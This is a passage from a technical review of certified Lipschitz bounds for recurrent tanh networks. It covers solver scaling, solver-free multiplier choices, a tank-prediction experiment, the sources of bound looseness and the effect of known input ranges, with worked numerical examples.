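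Speed is another matter, because the smaller matrices come at the price of more unknowns. For 32 neurons, each $P_t$ has 528 independent entries, so a horizon of 100 adds more than 52,000 unknowns to the original 3,201. Both groups found that splitting only pays off in deep networks:

- Xue and colleagues tested random networks with 10 to 50 neurons per layer and 5 to 50 layers. The split version was clearly faster beyond 20 layers, but not necessarily at 10 or fewer. They attribute this to the overhead of creating many small constraints and tying them together.
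- Pauli and colleagues used layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons on a laptop. The single large constraint was faster up to a depth of 8, and the layer-by-layer version was faster in deeper networks.

Pauli and colleagues found that constraints of intermediate size gave the shortest solve times. For a network with 32 layers of 32 neurons, the best size was four layers per constraint. With 64 neurons per layer, it was eight. The bound was the same in every case. By analogy, the program for a recurrent network with 32 neurons and a horizon of 100 might solve fastest with 25 constraints of 172 rows each, although neither team tested an unrolled recurrent network. For horizons below about ten steps, which matter most when a controller restarts its model often, the original single matrix is probably better.

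Two techniques from Xue and colleagues could also help with RNN-SDP. They found that the unsplit program was almost always significantly faster to solve through its dual, an equivalent problem that exchanges the roles of constraints and unknowns, but the dual brought no noticeable benefit for the split version. They also rescaled the weights of larger networks to keep the problem numerically well-conditioned.

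The layers of an unrolled recurrent network also share the same weights, which these feedforward methods do not use. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, deal with a similar repetition, since a one-dimensional convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position of a signal. Earlier approaches wrote the layer as one large matrix with many repeated entries. Pauli and colleagues instead describe it as a small dynamical system whose state stores the last few inputs, and use one matrix inequality for all positions. The computation needed to analyse the layer then depends on the filter length and the number of channels, but not on the length of the signal. The equivalent for a recurrent network is to keep $P$ and the multipliers constant over time, which makes the program independent of the horizon but loosens the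 bound from 0.943 to 1 in the running example.

### Choosing the multipliers without a solver

Another option is to fix the multipliers one step at a time, which avoids large programs. *ECLipsE* (2024) introduces two such algorithms for feedforward networks and reports that they are much faster than existing methods, with comparable bounds. The faster one, ECLipsE-Fast, requires no semidefinite programming.

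Adapted to an unrolled recurrent network, it starts with $S_0 = I$ and computes for $t = 1, 2, \dots$

$$\Gamma_t = W_h S_{t-1} W_h^\top + W_x W_x^\top, \qquad S_t = (2\Lambda_t - \Lambda_t\,\Gamma_t\,\Lambda_t)^{-1}, \qquad L_t^2 \le \|W_{\text{out}}\,S_t\,W_{\text{out}}^\top\|.$$

Here $\Lambda_t$ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers for step $t$, up to a common scaling. Any choice is valid if the matrix in brackets has only positive eigenvalues. ECLipsE-Fast uses $\Lambda_t = I/\|\Gamma_t\|$. For the running example this gives $\Gamma_1 = 0.89$ and $\Gamma_2 = 0.64 \times 0.89 + 0.25 = 0.8196$, the exact values. In general the result is never larger than the norm recursion's, because with this choice no eigenvalue of $S_t$ exceeds $\|\Gamma_t\|$.

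The algorithm chooses each $\Lambda_t$ without regard to what follows, so its bound can be loose. For the two independent neurons with recurrent weights 0.9 and 0.1, it gives a bound of 1.12 at $N = 1$, between the exact value of 1.005 and the norm recursion's 1.35. The more sensitive first neuron determines the common multiplier, even though the output does not depend on it. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* attributes the looseness to the order in which the algorithm chooses the multipliers. The best multipliers for the last hidden layer depend on the output weights, which the algorithm has not yet taken into account, and those for each earlier layer likewise depend on the layers after it.

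The paper proposes several other formulas for $\Lambda_t$. One of them gives each neuron its own multiplier, the reciprocal of the sum of absolute values in its row of $\Gamma_t$. This formula gives the exact constant in the example with two independent neurons. For a random feedforward network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, it lowered the bound from 74.57 to 67.64. It was also faster, because it replaces a singular value computation with a sum. However, a version of it raised the bound from 19.66 to 20.58 on a trained three-layer network with 200 neurons per layer. Since every formula gives a valid bound, one can compute them all and keep the smallest.

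For recurrent networks, working forwards also gives a bound for every horizon up to $N$ in a single pass, because the matrix $S_t$ does not depend on where the sequence ends. The best multipliers in RNN-SDP depend on the end point, so its solver has to start again for each horizon.

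## How far the certified bound lies from the true sensitivity

A certified bound can be valid but several times too large. To find out how loose RNN-SDP is, Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks and compared each bound with the largest sensitivity they could find by search. On average, the bound was less than 1% above the search result for sequences of length 1 and about 30% above it for long sequences.

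### The tank experiment

The networks learned to predict the water levels in a simulated chain of three tanks. Each tank has its own controlled inflow and also receives whatever flows out of the tank before it. If $s_{t,i}$ is the level in tank $i$, $u_{t,i}$ its inflow and $a_i$ a number that describes its outlet, one second of simulation is

$$s_{t+1,i} = s_{t,i} + u_{t,i} + a_{i-1}\sqrt{s_{t,i-1}} - a_i\sqrt{s_{t,i}},$$

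without the third term for the first tank. Hamelbeck and Schiffer generated 1,000 sequences of 100 steps, 70% for training and 30% for validation.

The training loss was the mean squared prediction error plus a penalty that rises steeply when $\|W_h\|$ exceeds 1 and is almost flat below that. Training stopped once $\|W_h\| < 1$ and the validation loss had not improved for ten passes through the data. The loss skipped roughly the first 25 predictions of each sequence so that the networks wouldn't learn from start-up effects. Training therefore didn't reward accurate predictions in those steps, although a controller that frequently restarts its model depends on them. The bound was also tightest for those steps.

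### Random search and gradient search

In the first search, which was random, Hamelbeck and Schiffer drew inputs uniformly between −1 and 1, added Gaussian noise with variance $10^{-3}$, and kept the largest ratio of output change to input change among $10^7$ samples. This ratio was always lower than the one from the second search, and the gap grew as the sequences got longer.

Random sampling makes long sequences look much safer than they are, as the running example, $h_t = \tanh(0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t)$, shows. For small signals the network is almost linear, so a disturbance achieves the full Lipschitz constant only if it points in the worst direction. Otherwise, the ratio of output change to input change is the constant times the cosine of the angle between the disturbance and the worst direction. At horizon 10 the input has 11 numbers, and the best of $10^7$ random directions reaches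 about 97% of the constant. At horizon 100 the input has 101 numbers, and the best sampled direction reaches only about half, while a typical one reaches a tenth. The tank networks have three inputs per step, so the space to search is even larger.

The second search used gradient ascent on the ratio itself, varying both the base input and the disturbance. Hamelbeck and Schiffer ran it from five random starting points and kept the largest ratio. For sequences of 100 steps, the worst pair of inputs it found differed only near the end. The running example behaves similarly, since the last ten inputs account for 99% of its squared constant.

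Gradient ascent can still stop at a local maximum, and other searches can miss much of the true sensitivity. For a ten-layer ReLU network, Scaman and Virmaux's nearly exact grid search found a sensitivity of 17.1. Evaluating the sensitivity at the data points found 10.04, and simulated annealing, a random search that occasionally accepts a worse point to escape local maxima, found 5.77. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant between switching points, so gradient ascent on the sensitivity has no slope to follow. A tanh network is smooth and easier to search, but it can also have local maxima.

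The search could also be simpler. Luo and colleagues use automatic differentiation to maximise the norm of the network's gradient. This works because the Lipschitz constant of a smooth function on a convex domain equals its largest gradient norm. With several outputs, the gradient becomes a matrix, and its largest singular value gives the sensitivity to the worst small disturbance at a given input. The search then only has to find the base input, which halves the number of variables.

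### What the two gaps show

Averaged over the 100 networks, the certified bound and the gradient-search result both fall as the sequence gets longer and level off at around ten steps. The running example has the same shape, because errors in $h_0$ matter most at the beginning. The gap between the two curves widens from under 1% to about 30% and then stays there.

The true constant lies between the two curves, so the average looseness for long sequences is at most 30%. If the search missed the worst case, the looseness is smaller. Hamelbeck and Schiffer think insufficient search does not explain the gap, but they don't report testing this, for example by checking whether more than five starting points would have raised the result.

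They also write that the certified bounds are within 1% of the largest constants observed. This and the 30% gap can both be true because the curves are highest at length 1, so the largest constant over all lengths is the one for a single step, where the gap is under 1%. A designer who wants one number that covers every prediction from step 1 to step 100 therefore gets a tight bound, at least on average. The 30% gap matters to someone who needs a separate bound for late predictions.

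A Lipschitz bound that is 30% too high makes an error bound 30% wider, and in a feedback loop it can decide whether a proof succeeds. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) includes a test that replaces a network with its Lipschitz bound, so the size of the matrix inequality doesn't depend on the network's depth. In its classical form, such a test requires the product of the gains around the loop to be below 1. If the rest of the loop has a gain of 0.7 and the network's true constant is 1.2, the product is 0.84 and the loop passes. With a bound of 1.56, 30% higher, the product is 1.09 and the test fails.

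The closest comparison among recurrent networks is with the F-16 models of Revay and colleagues, whose prescribed bounds of up to 40 were at most 14% above the observed gain. However, the percentages don't measure the same thing, because those bounds limit the gain over unlimited time and the networks satisfied them by construction.

### What the paper does not report

Hamelbeck and Schiffer report means but not how much the gap varies between networks, and some bounds can be very loose even when the means are close. Suppose one network has a search result of 1 and a bound of 2, and another has 3 and 3.2. The average bound is 30% above the average search result, although the first network's bound is twice its search result.

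The paper doesn't report the number of hidden neurons or the solving time, so a reader can't judge whether the method would be practical for a larger network. It also leaves out the final values of $\|W_h\|$ and the accuracy of the predictions.

There is also no baseline that uses only weight norms, though one might have done well here. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the product of the norms is loose mainly when it isn't penalised during training, and that penalising it makes it tight. Hamelbeck and Schiffer penalised one of the norms in the product, but only when it exceeded 1.

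Kuang and colleagues also improve the norm product by rescaling. An activation layer acts on a small disturbance as a diagonal matrix $D$ of slopes. For any diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive entries, $\Lambda^{-1} D \Lambda = D$. One can therefore multiply the columns of one weight matrix by positive numbers and divide the matching rows of the previous matrix by the same numbers. The network's sensitivity stays the same, but the product of the norms changes, and an optimiser can look for the scaling that makes it smallest. On a three-layer ReLU classifier for MNIST they obtained these bounds:

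| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 26.78 | – |
| Norm product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling alone achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. The experiment includes no estimate of the true constant, so it compares the bounds only with one another.

Rescaling neurons also tightens the bound for recurrent networks. In an earlier example, one neuron receives another's previous state with weight 10. The true constant is 10, but the norm recursion gives a bound of 1,005 after three steps. Rescaling the first neuron by $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ keeps the bound below 20 at every horizon.

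Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested only networks in which disturbances fade quickly. The sensitivity curves level off after about ten steps, so only about ten layers of the unrolled network contribute much to the bound. In a weakly contracting network, where disturbances last for hundreds of steps, looseness could build up over many more layers. The experiment also did not include LSTMs or GRUs.

### Slopes that never occur together

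Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the 30% to over-approximations that compound through "recursive bounding and local slope restrictions". But only the variant with known input ranges uses those steps. The basic method uses the fixed slope interval $[0, 1]$ and solves a single program for each length, so its looseness must have another source.

Two candidates are easy to separate. Let $D_t$ be the diagonal matrix of activation slopes at step $t$. For two steps, small changes in $(x_2, x_1, h_0)$ reach the output through the matrix

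$$W_{\text{out}} D_2\,\big(\,W_x \quad W_h D_1 W_x \quad W_h D_1 W_h\,\big).$$

The true Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest norm of this matrix over all slopes that the network can actually produce. If every slope may instead take any value in $[0, 1]$, independently of the others, the maximum is a possibly larger number $L_{\text{slopes}}$. Scaman and Virmaux use the same quantity for feedforward networks and note that it is itself hard to compute. The program's bound can't be smaller, so

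$$L \ \le\ L_{\text{slopes}} \ \le\ L_{\text{SDP}}.$$

The first inequality is the price of treating slopes as independent. The second is the price of the relaxation.

At length 1, allowing every combination of slopes does not loosen the bound if $W_h$ is invertible, because the unrestricted initial state can then give every neuron any pre-activation and therefore any slope. The gap of less than 1% at this length therefore comes only from the relaxation and the imperfect search.

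From the second step on, the network itself produces the state, and only the new inputs are free. Three inputs can set the pre-activations of three neurons to any values, but not those of 30, so the missing neuron count matters here too. If the networks had only three neurons, the slopes would generally be independent at every step, and the 30% would have to come from the relaxation or the search.

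A network from an earlier section, in which two neurons both receive $k(h_1 - h_2) + x$ and the output is $h_1$, shows the first price by itself. With $k = 0.45$ it has $\|W_h\| = 0.9$, so it meets the condition that Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained for. At length 1, the true constant and the program's bound are both $\sqrt{1 + 2k^2} \approx 1.185$. After the first step the two states agree, so the true constant drops to 1. The slope limits still allow the states to differ, and the bound falls only to 1.133 at length 2 and to

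$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - k^2}} \approx 1.120$$

for long sequences. A bound that is exact at first and then settles at a fixed percentage above the truth is the pattern in the tank experiment, though this doesn't prove that the cause is the same.

Biases decide which slopes can occur together, and the program doesn't contain them. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, give the example

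$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x) = x - 1.$$

The true constant is 1, because one neuron switches off where the other switches on. The smallest bound that LipSDP can certify is 2, which would be the true constant if both slopes could be 1 at once. If the second bias is changed slightly, to give $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.1 - x)$, both neurons are active between 1 and 1.1, and the function has slope 2 there. The bound is still 2, but it is now exact.

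Kuang and colleagues prove that this effect can be much larger. For both ReLU and tanh, they construct networks with one hidden layer of $d$ neurons whose true Lipschitz constant can be anything from 0 to a value proportional to $d$, depending only on the biases. In a deep network, the looseness of a bound that ignores biases can multiply from layer to layer.

For ReLU networks, one can enforce the missing condition, but this takes more computation. Sbihi and colleagues do so with a mixed-integer program in which an on-off pattern counts only if some input produces it. They show that the program gives the exact constant for almost all ReLU networks but report no numerical solutions. *ExLipBaB* (2026) uses branch and bound for networks with piecewise linear activations. It divides the input space into regions, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the constant, and always splits the region with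 the largest upper bound. One could use such a method on a small, unrolled recurrent ReLU network to measure how far the RNN-SDP bound lies above the true constant. For tanh networks, the interval method of Guo and colleagues could do this at short horizons.

### The price of the relaxation

Fazlyab and colleagues state their matrix condition as sufficient for a Lipschitz bound. It need not be necessary, even if the network can produce every relevant combination of slopes. Take three unit vectors $g_1, g_2, g_3$ in the plane, 120° apart, and the network

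$$y = \tanh(g_1^\top x) + \tanh(g_2^\top x) + \tanh(g_3^\top x).$$

If one slope is 1 and the others are 0, the sensitivity is 1. If two slopes are 1, it is $\|g_1 + g_2\| = 1$. If all three are 1, the vectors cancel and it is 0. No other combination gives more, so $L_{\text{slopes}} = 1$. The network's sensitivity comes arbitrarily close to 1 as $x$ moves far out at a right angle to $g_1$, because the first neuron keeps slope 1 while the other two saturate, so $L = 1$ as well.

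By symmetry, the best multipliers in LipSDP are equal. The condition then requires $\lambda \ge 1.5$ and $\rho \ge 0.75\,\lambda$, so the smallest possible bound is $\sqrt{1.125} \approx 1.061$, which is 6% too high. The bound is loose because it must also hold for mixtures of several disturbances in which each neuron satisfies its slope inequality only on average, and no single disturbance can produce the result of such a mixture.

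Gradient ascent over the slopes, instead of the inputs, could show how much each source of looseness contributes to the 30% gap. It would give a lower bound on $L_{\text{slopes}}$. If this lower bound came close to the certified bound, the relaxation would account for little of the gap, and a substantially tighter bound would need information about which slopes occur together.

### A norm that allows the wrong disturbances

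Even the exact Lipschitz constant can give a loose error bound if the norm doesn't match the disturbance. A sensor data sheet usually gives a limit on the error of each reading, while the Euclidean norm measures the whole sequence of errors.

Suppose the input of the running example has an error of at most 0.01 at each step, and the initial state is known exactly. Over 100 steps the errors have a norm of at most 0.1. With a known initial state the Lipschitz constant is 0.833, so the output error is at most 0.083. The actual worst case is an error of 0.01 in the same direction at every step, which leads to

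$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \cdots) = 0.025.$$

| Steps | Euclidean bound | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 5 | 0.0176 | 0.0168 |
| 10 | 0.0262 | 0.0223 |
| 100 | 0.0833 | 0.0250 |
| 1,000 | 0.2635 | 0.0250 |

At five steps the certified bound is 5% above the true sensitivity. At 100 steps it is more than three times too large, and it keeps growing with the square root of the sequence length. The bound covers every disturbance of norm 0.1, including those concentrated in the last few inputs. The worst of these has an error of 0.06 in the final reading, six times the sensor's error limit.

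For long sequences, this loss is far larger than the 30% in the tank experiment, and a tighter bound on the Euclidean constant would not reduce it. One alternative is to measure the disturbance by its largest component. Luo and colleagues define Lipschitz constants with different norms for input and output, which covers this case. Wang, Prakriya and Jha bound sensitivity to such disturbances with semidefinite programs, and report bounds 20–60% tighter than those of existing tools on small feedforward networks. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) compares relaxations for the same norm on random networks with one hidden layer. Its semidefinite method ran faster and gave tighter bounds than a linear-programming method when the networks were dense or nearly dense.

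### Separate weights for the initial state and the inputs

RNN-SDP can also deal with this problem itself after a small change. In the original program, every part of the input has the same weight $\rho$. If the initial state has its own weight $\rho_h$ and the input at step $t$ has weight $\rho_t$, the certificate becomes

$$\|\Delta y_N\|^2 \le \rho_h\,\|\Delta h_0\|^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{N} \rho_t\,\|\Delta x_t\|^2.$$

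Only the blocks $-\rho I$ in the matrix change. If the initial error is at most $\varepsilon_h$ and the input error at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, the solver minimises $\rho_h\varepsilon_h^2 + \sum_t \rho_t\varepsilon_t^2$. The objective is still linear in the unknowns, so the problem remains a semidefinite program.

Consider first the initial state. A controller restarts the running example every five steps from an estimate that may be wrong by 0.3, and the input errors have a total norm of at most 0.02. The single constant at this horizon is 0.853, and it gives an error bound of

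$$0.853 \times \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.256.$$

A single shared weight counts the initial error as heavily as an error in the latest inputs, although most of the initial error has faded by step 5. With separate weights, the best choice is $\rho_h \approx 0.125$ for the initial state and 4.49 for all the inputs, and the bound drops to 0.114. The designer can also use the two weights to judge whether a better state estimate or a better sensor would help more. Here the initial error accounts for 0.098 of the 0.114.

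*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the semidefinite bounds for feedforward networks to chosen groups of inputs and outputs. For an unrolled recurrent network, one such bound could cover the initial state and another could cover the inputs. The sum of the two effects would then bound the total error. In this example the result is again 0.114.

Weights that vary from step to step remove the loss caused by the norm. For the sensor with errors of at most 0.01 over 100 steps, the weights $\rho_t = 1.25 \times 0.8^{100-t}$ are largest for recent inputs. They satisfy the program's condition and add up to 6.25, so the squared output error is at most $6.25 \times 0.01^2$. The output error is therefore at most 0.025, which is exactly the true worst case.

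With more than one neuron, the bound can still be loose. For the two-neuron network with $k = 0.45$, the same sensor and a known initial state, a single Euclidean constant gives an error bound of 0.112 after 100 steps. Using separate weights for each step reduces this to 0.018. The true worst case is 0.010, and the remaining gap arises entirely because the bound allows combinations of slopes that never occur together.

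## What a known input range does to the bound

The basic RNN-SDP bound holds for every input, including values that no sensor would report. Engineers usually normalise a network's inputs to a fixed range such as [−1, 1], and Hamelbeck and Schiffer extended their program to use that range. The range limits each neuron's pre-activation, which limits the slopes that tanh can have there. In their experiment, using the range lowered the bound by only 1.1% on average. Small examples show why, and include cases where a known range lowers the bound by two thirds or more.

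### From an input box to slope intervals

The extension starts from a box, meaning a lower and upper limit for every input. At each time step, it computes the range of each pre-activation, converts that range into slope limits, and computes a box for the new hidden state.

Suppose input $j$ lies within $r_j$ of a central value $\bar x_j$, and component $j$ of the previous state lies within $q_j$ of $\bar h_j$. The pre-activation of neuron $i$ is a weighted sum, so it is largest when every variable sits at whichever end of its range pushes the sum up. It therefore lies in the interval $[m_i - w_i,\ m_i + w_i]$ with

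$$m_i = b_i + \sum_j W_{x,ij}\,\bar x_j + \sum_j W_{h,ij}\,\bar h_j, \qquad w_i = \sum_j |W_{x,ij}|\,r_j + \sum_j |W_{h,ij}|\,q_j.$$

The slope of tanh at $v$ is $1 - \tanh^2(v)$, which is 1 at zero and falls symmetrically on both sides. The lowest slope is therefore at the end of the interval farther from zero:

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \tanh^2(|m_i| + w_i).$$

If the interval contains zero, the highest slope is $\beta_i = 1$. Otherwise it is at the nearer end, and

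$$\beta_i = 1 - \tanh^2(|m_i| - w_i).$$

For example, a pre-activation between −1 and 1 gives slopes between 0.42 and 1.

Since tanh is increasing, the new state of neuron $i$ lies between $\tanh(m_i - w_i)$ and $\tanh(m_i + w_i)$. These limits form the state box for the next step. For the initial state, Hamelbeck and Schiffer use [−1, 1] in every component, because all values of tanh lie in that range.

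The case distinction for $\beta_i$ is easy to get wrong. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, which refines slopes in feedforward networks, gives the correct general rule, which is to use the smallest and largest slopes on the interval. But its printed formula for tanh always evaluates the upper limit at the endpoint nearer to zero. For the interval [−1, 1] this gives 0.42, although tanh has slope 1 at zero. A program that used this formula could return an invalid bound.

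### Entering the intervals into the program

In the basic program all neurons share the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Now each neuron has its own pair at each time step, so two diagonal matrices replace the scalars. $D_\times$ contains the products $\alpha_i\beta_i$ and $D_+$ the sums $\alpha_i + \beta_i$, and the weighted sum of slope inequalities becomes

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} A \\ B \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} -2D_\times T & D_+ T \\ D_+ T & -2T \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} A \\ B \end{pmatrix}.$$

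The rest of the program stays the same. The program has as many unknowns and rows as before, and computing the intervals takes little time compared with solving the program. If a lower slope is above zero, $Q$ gains entries that link $x_t$ with $h_{t-1}$. A solver can still split the matrix along the chain of time steps, because both variables belong to the same group.

Narrower slope intervals can never make the bound worse. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* proves this for feedforward networks, and the same argument applies to unrolled recurrent networks. Every slope in the narrower interval is also in the wider one, so a proof that works with the wider interval also works with the narrower one.

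Some methods without a solver can give a larger bound when a slope interval shrinks. One is the earlier split of tanh into a linear part and a remainder. If all neurons have the same slope interval, its midpoint is the best slope for the linear part. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) points out that with unequal intervals, using the midpoints can give a worse bound than the norm product. For example, two neurons might receive the same input and have their outputs added. If both slopes are in [0, 1], the midpoint split gives $1 + 1 = 2$, the same as the norm product. If the second interval shrinks to [0.9, 1], the linear part rises to $0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45$ and the remainder falls only to 0.71, so the bound rises to 2.16.

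### Why both inputs must lie in the box

The slope inequality compares two runs. By the mean value theorem, the ratio $\Delta h/\Delta v$ equals the slope of tanh at some point between the two pre-activations. If both pre-activations lie in the computed interval, that point does too, and the slope limits apply. If either run leaves the box, the slope limits may not apply.

For the running example, $h_t = \tanh(0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t + b)$ with $b = 1.5$, the two-step bound is 0.288 when the inputs and $h_0$ stay in [−1, 1]. If a faulty sensor reports −3 twice while $h_0 = 0$, both pre-activations are zero, so tanh has slope 1 at both steps and the sensitivity is 0.905, more than three times the bound.

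The box must also contain the disturbed inputs. If the true input can be anywhere in [−1, 1] and the sensor error can reach 0.02, the box must cover [−1.02, 1.02]. Normalisation alone doesn't guarantee any range, because engineers usually choose the scaling from training data, and later readings can fall outside that data's range.

The bound for the box holds for all raw inputs if the software clips them first, replacing any value above 1 with 1 and any value below −1 with −1, and does the same to the supplied initial state. This works because clipping never magnifies a difference. It changes the predictions only for inputs outside the box, where the network had no training data if the box came from that data.

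### The measured gain

Hamelbeck and Schiffer applied the extension to the same 100 tank networks as before, with inputs in [−1, 1]. The reductions were smallest for short sequences:

| Sequence length | Average reduction of the bound |
|---|---|
| 1–10 steps | 0.8% |
| 10–50 steps | 1.2% |
| 50–100 steps | 1.3% |
| All lengths | 1.1% |

The histogram's caption gives 1.2% for long sequences instead of 1.3%. The caption is probably right, because if every length counts equally, 1.3% would give an overall average of about 1.2%, while 1.2% is compatible with the reported average of 1.1%. The histogram's axis ends at 3%, so none of the networks has a large gain.

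For long sequences, a reduction of 1.3% narrows the 30% gap between the bound and the search result to about 28%.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer also repeated the gradient search with the inputs confined to [−1, 1], and the largest sensitivity hardly changed. They conclude that the most sensitive inputs already lie in this range, which is consistent with tanh being steepest near zero. They consider the gain too small to justify the added complexity and replacing a globally valid bound with one that holds only for the normalised range.

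Their explanation accounts for the search results. If the worst inputs are inside the box, the true constant for the box equals the global one, and no method can certify less. But it doesn't explain why the certified bound stayed so far above the search result. With a gap of 30%, a perfect method could have lowered the bound by up to 23% without going below the sensitivity found inside the box. The extension achieved about a twentieth of that. (At length 1 the gap was below 1%, so there was almost nothing to gain.)

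That conclusion is reasonable for these networks, but a designer can use both bounds, since the global bound holds for all inputs and the local bound holds for pairs of inputs inside the box. Computing both requires solving a second set of optimization programs.

### One neuron with and without a bias

The running example shows when the upper slope falls. With inputs and $h_0$ in [−1, 1], the first two steps have these intervals:

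| Bias | Step | Pre-activation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$ | 1 | −1.30 to 1.30 | 0.257 to 1 |
| $b = 0$ | 2 | −1.19 to 1.19 | 0.310 to 1 |
| $b = 1.5$ | 1 | 0.20 to 2.80 | 0.015 to 0.961 |
| $b = 1.5$ | 2 | 1.16 to 2.79 | 0.015 to 0.327 |

Without a bias, every interval contains zero, so the upper slope stays at 1. The lower slopes rise well above zero, but with a single neuron this leaves the two-step bound at 0.905, because the worst case has the highest slope at every step. No tighter bound is possible, since the network reaches this sensitivity at $x_1 = x_2 = h_0 = 0$, in the middle of the box. Hamelbeck and Schiffer's explanation is correct in this case.

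With $b = 1.5$ neither interval contains zero. The recursion for a single neuron now includes the upper slope $\beta_t$ at each step:

$$r_t = \beta_t^2\,(0.64\,r_{t-1} + 0.25), \qquad r_0 = 1, \qquad L_N = \sqrt{r_N}.$$

This gives $r_1 = 0.924 \times 0.89 = 0.822$ and $r_2 = 0.107 \times 0.776 = 0.083$, so the two-step bound is 0.288 instead of 0.905. This bound is also the true Lipschitz constant for the box, because both slopes reach their highest values together at the corner where both inputs and $h_0$ equal −1.

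At other horizons the gain is very different:

| Horizon $N$ | Any inputs and $h_0$ | Inputs and $h_0$ in [−1, 1] | Inputs in [−1, 1], $h_0$ in [0.9, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.943 | 0.907 | 0.114 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.288 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.880 | 0.075 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.853 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| ∞ | 0.833 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

For long sequences, the known input range lowers the bound by a factor of almost 15. But a designer who wants a single bound that covers every prediction takes the maximum over all horizons. With $h_0$ anywhere in [−1, 1], this maximum falls only 4%, from 0.943 to 0.907, because this wide range leaves the first neuron update almost as steep as before. With the narrower initial range in the last column, the maximum is 0.114.

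A bias of 1.5 is large for this neuron. At the first step, the pre-activation interval excludes zero only if $|b|$ exceeds $0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$. But after many steps, it excludes zero for any $|b|$ above 0.5, because the state box moves away from zero.

An off-centre input range has the same effect as a bias. If $b = 0$ but the inputs stay between 0.6 and 1, the bound for long sequences falls from 0.833 to 0.285. A tank that always runs at high inflow might have such an input range. Hamelbeck and Schiffer used the full normalised range, which is centred on zero.

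In a larger network, the reduction in the bound also depends on how much the biased neurons contributed to it. Suppose two neurons have the weights of the running example and separate inputs, one with $b = 0$ and the other with $b = 1.5$. If the output is the sum of their states, the long-sequence bound falls 29%, from 1.179 to 0.835. If the network returns the two states as separate outputs, the bound stays at 0.833, because the unbiased neuron alone determines it.

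For ReLU, a neuron's slope is exactly 1 if its whole pre-activation interval is positive and exactly 0 if the whole interval is negative. In both cases, the neuron is linear within the box. If the interval contains zero, the slope limits stay at 0 and 1, so the range adds no information. If every neuron in a layer is linear, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* merges that layer with the next one, which makes the program smaller. If only some are linear, the multipliers of those neurons can grow without limit and without changing the bound, so the method sets them to a moderate size to avoid numerical errors.

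### Where a higher minimum slope helps

Lower slope limits matter when neurons partly cancel each other. For the network $y = \tanh(x) - \tanh(x)$, the global LipSDP bound is 1 because the two slopes can differ by as much as 1. If $x$ stays in [−1, 1], both slopes are at least 0.42, so they can differ by at most 0.58.

The program of Fazlyab and colleagues confirms this. Let $a$ be the input change and $c_1$, $c_2$ the output changes of the two neurons. Write $c_i = \tfrac12(\alpha+\beta)\,a + e_i$, so that $e_i$ is the deviation from the middle slope. The slope inequality becomes $\tfrac14(\beta-\alpha)^2a^2 - e_i^2 \ge 0$. With the same multiplier $\lambda$ for both neurons, the condition is

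$$(e_1 - e_2)^2 - \rho a^2 + 2\lambda\Big[\tfrac12(\beta-\alpha)^2a^2 - e_1^2 - e_2^2\Big] \le 0.$$

The inequality holds for $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = (\beta-\alpha)^2$, since the left-hand side is then $-(e_1+e_2)^2$. The bound is therefore $\beta - \alpha$, and no smaller bound is possible while the two slopes can vary independently.

For a pre-activation between $-r$ and $r$, the difference $\beta - \alpha$ equals $\tanh^2(r)$:

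| Range of the pre-activation | Bound (true constant 0) |
|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.21 |
| ±1 | 0.58 |
| ±2 | 0.93 |
| ±3 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | 1 |

Knowing the input range barely tightens the bound when the range extends beyond ±2. Splitting the range can still help. Dividing [−1, 1] into ten equal pieces and taking the largest bound over the pieces gives 0.15 instead of 0.58. This bound is valid for the whole range because the line between any two inputs consists of segments that each lie in one piece. In an unrolled network, however, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs and time steps.

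The recurrent network from earlier sections, in which two neurons both receive $k(h_1 - h_2) + x$ and the output is $h_1$, combines cancellation with feedback. For $k = 0.45$ its true long-sequence constant is 1 and its global bound is 1.120. With inputs and initial states in [−1, 1], the pre-activation intervals settle at about ±1.86, so the slopes are at least 0.093. The largest possible difference between the two slopes is then $g = 0.907$ instead of 1, and the long-sequence bound becomes

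$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - g^2k^2}} \approx 1.095.$$

| Length | Global bound | Bound for the box | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.185 | 1.185 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.133 | 1.113 | 1.8% |
| Long | 1.120 | 1.095 | 2.2% |

These reductions are about as small as those in the tank experiment, and they also grow with the sequence length. The box still includes the most sensitive inputs, so the upper slopes remain at 1, and the reductions come entirely from a slight increase in the lower slopes. The same may be true of the tank networks, but Hamelbeck and Schiffer don't report the slope intervals or biases needed to check.

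The example also shows that the interval calculation can overestimate the pre-activation's range. It gives ±1.86 because it treats the two states as independent. They are always equal after the first step, so the true pre-activation is just $x$ and stays within ±1. With the correct range, the bound would be 1.036. Sharper ways of computing such ranges exist for feedforward networks.

### Which networks and ranges should benefit

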